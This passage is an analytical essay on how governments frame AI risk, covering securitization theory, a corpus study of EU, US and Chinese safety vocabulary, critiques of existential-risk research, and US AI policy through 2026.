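Some of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's classifications are debatable. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this as threat-based macrosecuritization. They class statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which also warn of existential danger to humanity, as risk-based because they propose research and international governance.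 But the Center for AI Safety statement, like the others, proposed no exceptional measures, so another reader could reasonably have put them all in the same category.

Biden's order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Corry expects risk politics to produce long-term programmes, but a programme created by executive order can end when a new president takes office, which is a problem for defenders of risk management. The order also used the language of risk while relying partly on a security power. Its reporting requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

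Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that protecting national security can sometimes protect humanity too. For example, a government might make companies protect their AI models from Chinese spies, which would also keep the models from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 largely for its own security, and an international ban followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly expanded its own programme. Their employer, the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, funded the study and has an interest in governments taking such dangers seriously.

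### One vocabulary for different problems

To manage AI as a shared risk, governments need some agreement on what they are managing. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. It maps which words appear within 15 words of each other and scores each pair on a scale where 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always appear together.

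| Place | Most connected term | Word most closely linked to "safety" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | High risk | Health | 0.52 |
| **United States** | Risk | Robustness | 0.38 |
| **China** | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Stability | 0.24 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that has to support social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three governments use the same words for different things. The most important example is the Chinese term *anquan*, which covers both the safety of a machine and the security of the state. Chinese and American officials could therefore agree to promote "AI safety" while meaning quite different policies.

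The evidence for the American result is weak. A 15-word window that moves one word at a time captures each use of a word in 15 windows, and "robustness" appeared in exactly 15 of the American windows. The closest link to "safety" therefore seems to come from a single use of "robustness". The European result rests on much more evidence, but partly reflects the AI Act's repetition of the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". Guo and Zhang also give Biden's order as an example of an American text, so their account of the United States includes a policy that Trump has revoked.

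They go too far when they argue that technical adjustments cannot align these systems, because governments can agree on a specific measure without sharing a general idea of safety. In November 2024, for example, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which both could support regardless of what *anquan* means.

### The case for normal politics

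Critics of the catastrophe narrative think that even risk management gives speculation too much influence. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to identify their assumptions. They selected these from 233 papers found in two large academic databases in September 2024, after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria.

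Bareis and colleagues found that many papers described AI as a rival to humans, predicted when it would overtake them and put numbers on the danger. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation look like measurement, and make authors look like experts who can calculate the future. Almost none of the papers considered who would own powerful AI, or the chips, money, electricity and political decisions it would depend on.

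Politicians who spend a year on a possible machine takeover have less time for existing problems, such as the power of a few large companies or the use of AI in policing. The companies that build AI can also benefit from dramatic warnings, which make their products sound very powerful. Bareis and colleagues therefore want regulators to concentrate on how people build, own and use AI now. They do not use Corry's categories, but much of what they want discussed, such as ownership and infrastructure, belongs to normal politics.

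They are persuasive in criticizing the neglect of conditions that make harm possible, and this criticism is close to Corry's own approach. Those conditions include which companies control the chips and who can inspect them. Asking about them could improve policy on catastrophic risk as well as present harms.

They are less convincing when they dismiss the danger as a "wishful worry", a phrase they borrow for problems that would be nice to have. Showing that 81 papers argue badly does not show that the danger is small. AI has also become far more capable since September 2024, which weakens the doubts some of the papers raised about slowing progress.

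Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the idea that catastrophe stories distract the public, although legislators can deal with fewer issues at once than voters can worry about. California's legislation partly supports the critics. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harm from models more powerful than any then in use. The governor vetoed it, but the law the state later passed still concentrates on sudden disasters.

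### Recent American policy

Recent decisions by the US government favor the threat approach, treating AI mainly as something to protect and other countries as the source of danger. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that promised to protect American ideas from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). That month he also signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum told agencies to guard advanced models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

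On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect the interests of all Americans. The referent object is therefore the nation and its lead in superintelligence, and the choice of an intelligence chief suggests threat logic.

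The task force's work looks more like risk governance. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and others. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force began by telling AI companies to report incidents. A few days before the announcement, Trump had said leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves.

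The government has been much stricter with Chinese companies. In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Some Chinese companies responded by renting these chips in data centers in other countries.

The chip controls combine both logics. They govern computing power, a condition for building dangerous AI, but do so to restrain a particular rival. The referent object seems to be American security and the country's lead over China. Licensing is a routine tool of trade policy, but officials introduced these controls through an interim final rule, which takes effect before they consider public comments.

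At home, Trump has put the American lead in AI ahead of safety rules. In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, he signed one that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also told officials to review what the government had done under Biden's order and undo anything that stood in the way of the new policy. In a December 2025 order, he called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

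| Decision or statement | Referent object | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| **June directives** | American AI and computer networks | Stronger cyber defences and faster military use |
| **Task force** | American leadership and interests | Consultation, a report and requests to companies |
| **Chip export controls** | American security and its lead over China | Binding controls on access to chips |
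| **Orders on AI leadership and state laws** | American leadership | Lighter federal rules and court challenges to state laws |

None of the four makes humanity the referent object, which fits Sears's finding about rival powers. A measure meant to protect everyone from a decisive catastrophe would also limit dangerous uses of chips in American data centers, because an AI system that escaped control in Texas would be as dangerous as one that escaped in Beijing. The chip controls could still help other countries by slowing the spread of powerful models, but they could also lead Chinese developers to hurry or to spend less time on safety.

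The events only partly match what the other two camps want. The task force's request for incident reports resembles the risk management that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend, but the accord is voluntary, so officials can enforce little of it. Trump's orders trade safety rules against competitiveness, which is normal politics, but striking down state laws could leave the present harms that worry Bareis and colleagues as unregulated as the speculative ones. The task force's report, due in early 2027, will be a better test. If it recommends binding safety rules for American companies even where those rules reduce their lead, the government will have begun to treat AI itself as a danger, but if it recommends only stronger defences against China, the government will still be treating the loss of the race as the danger.
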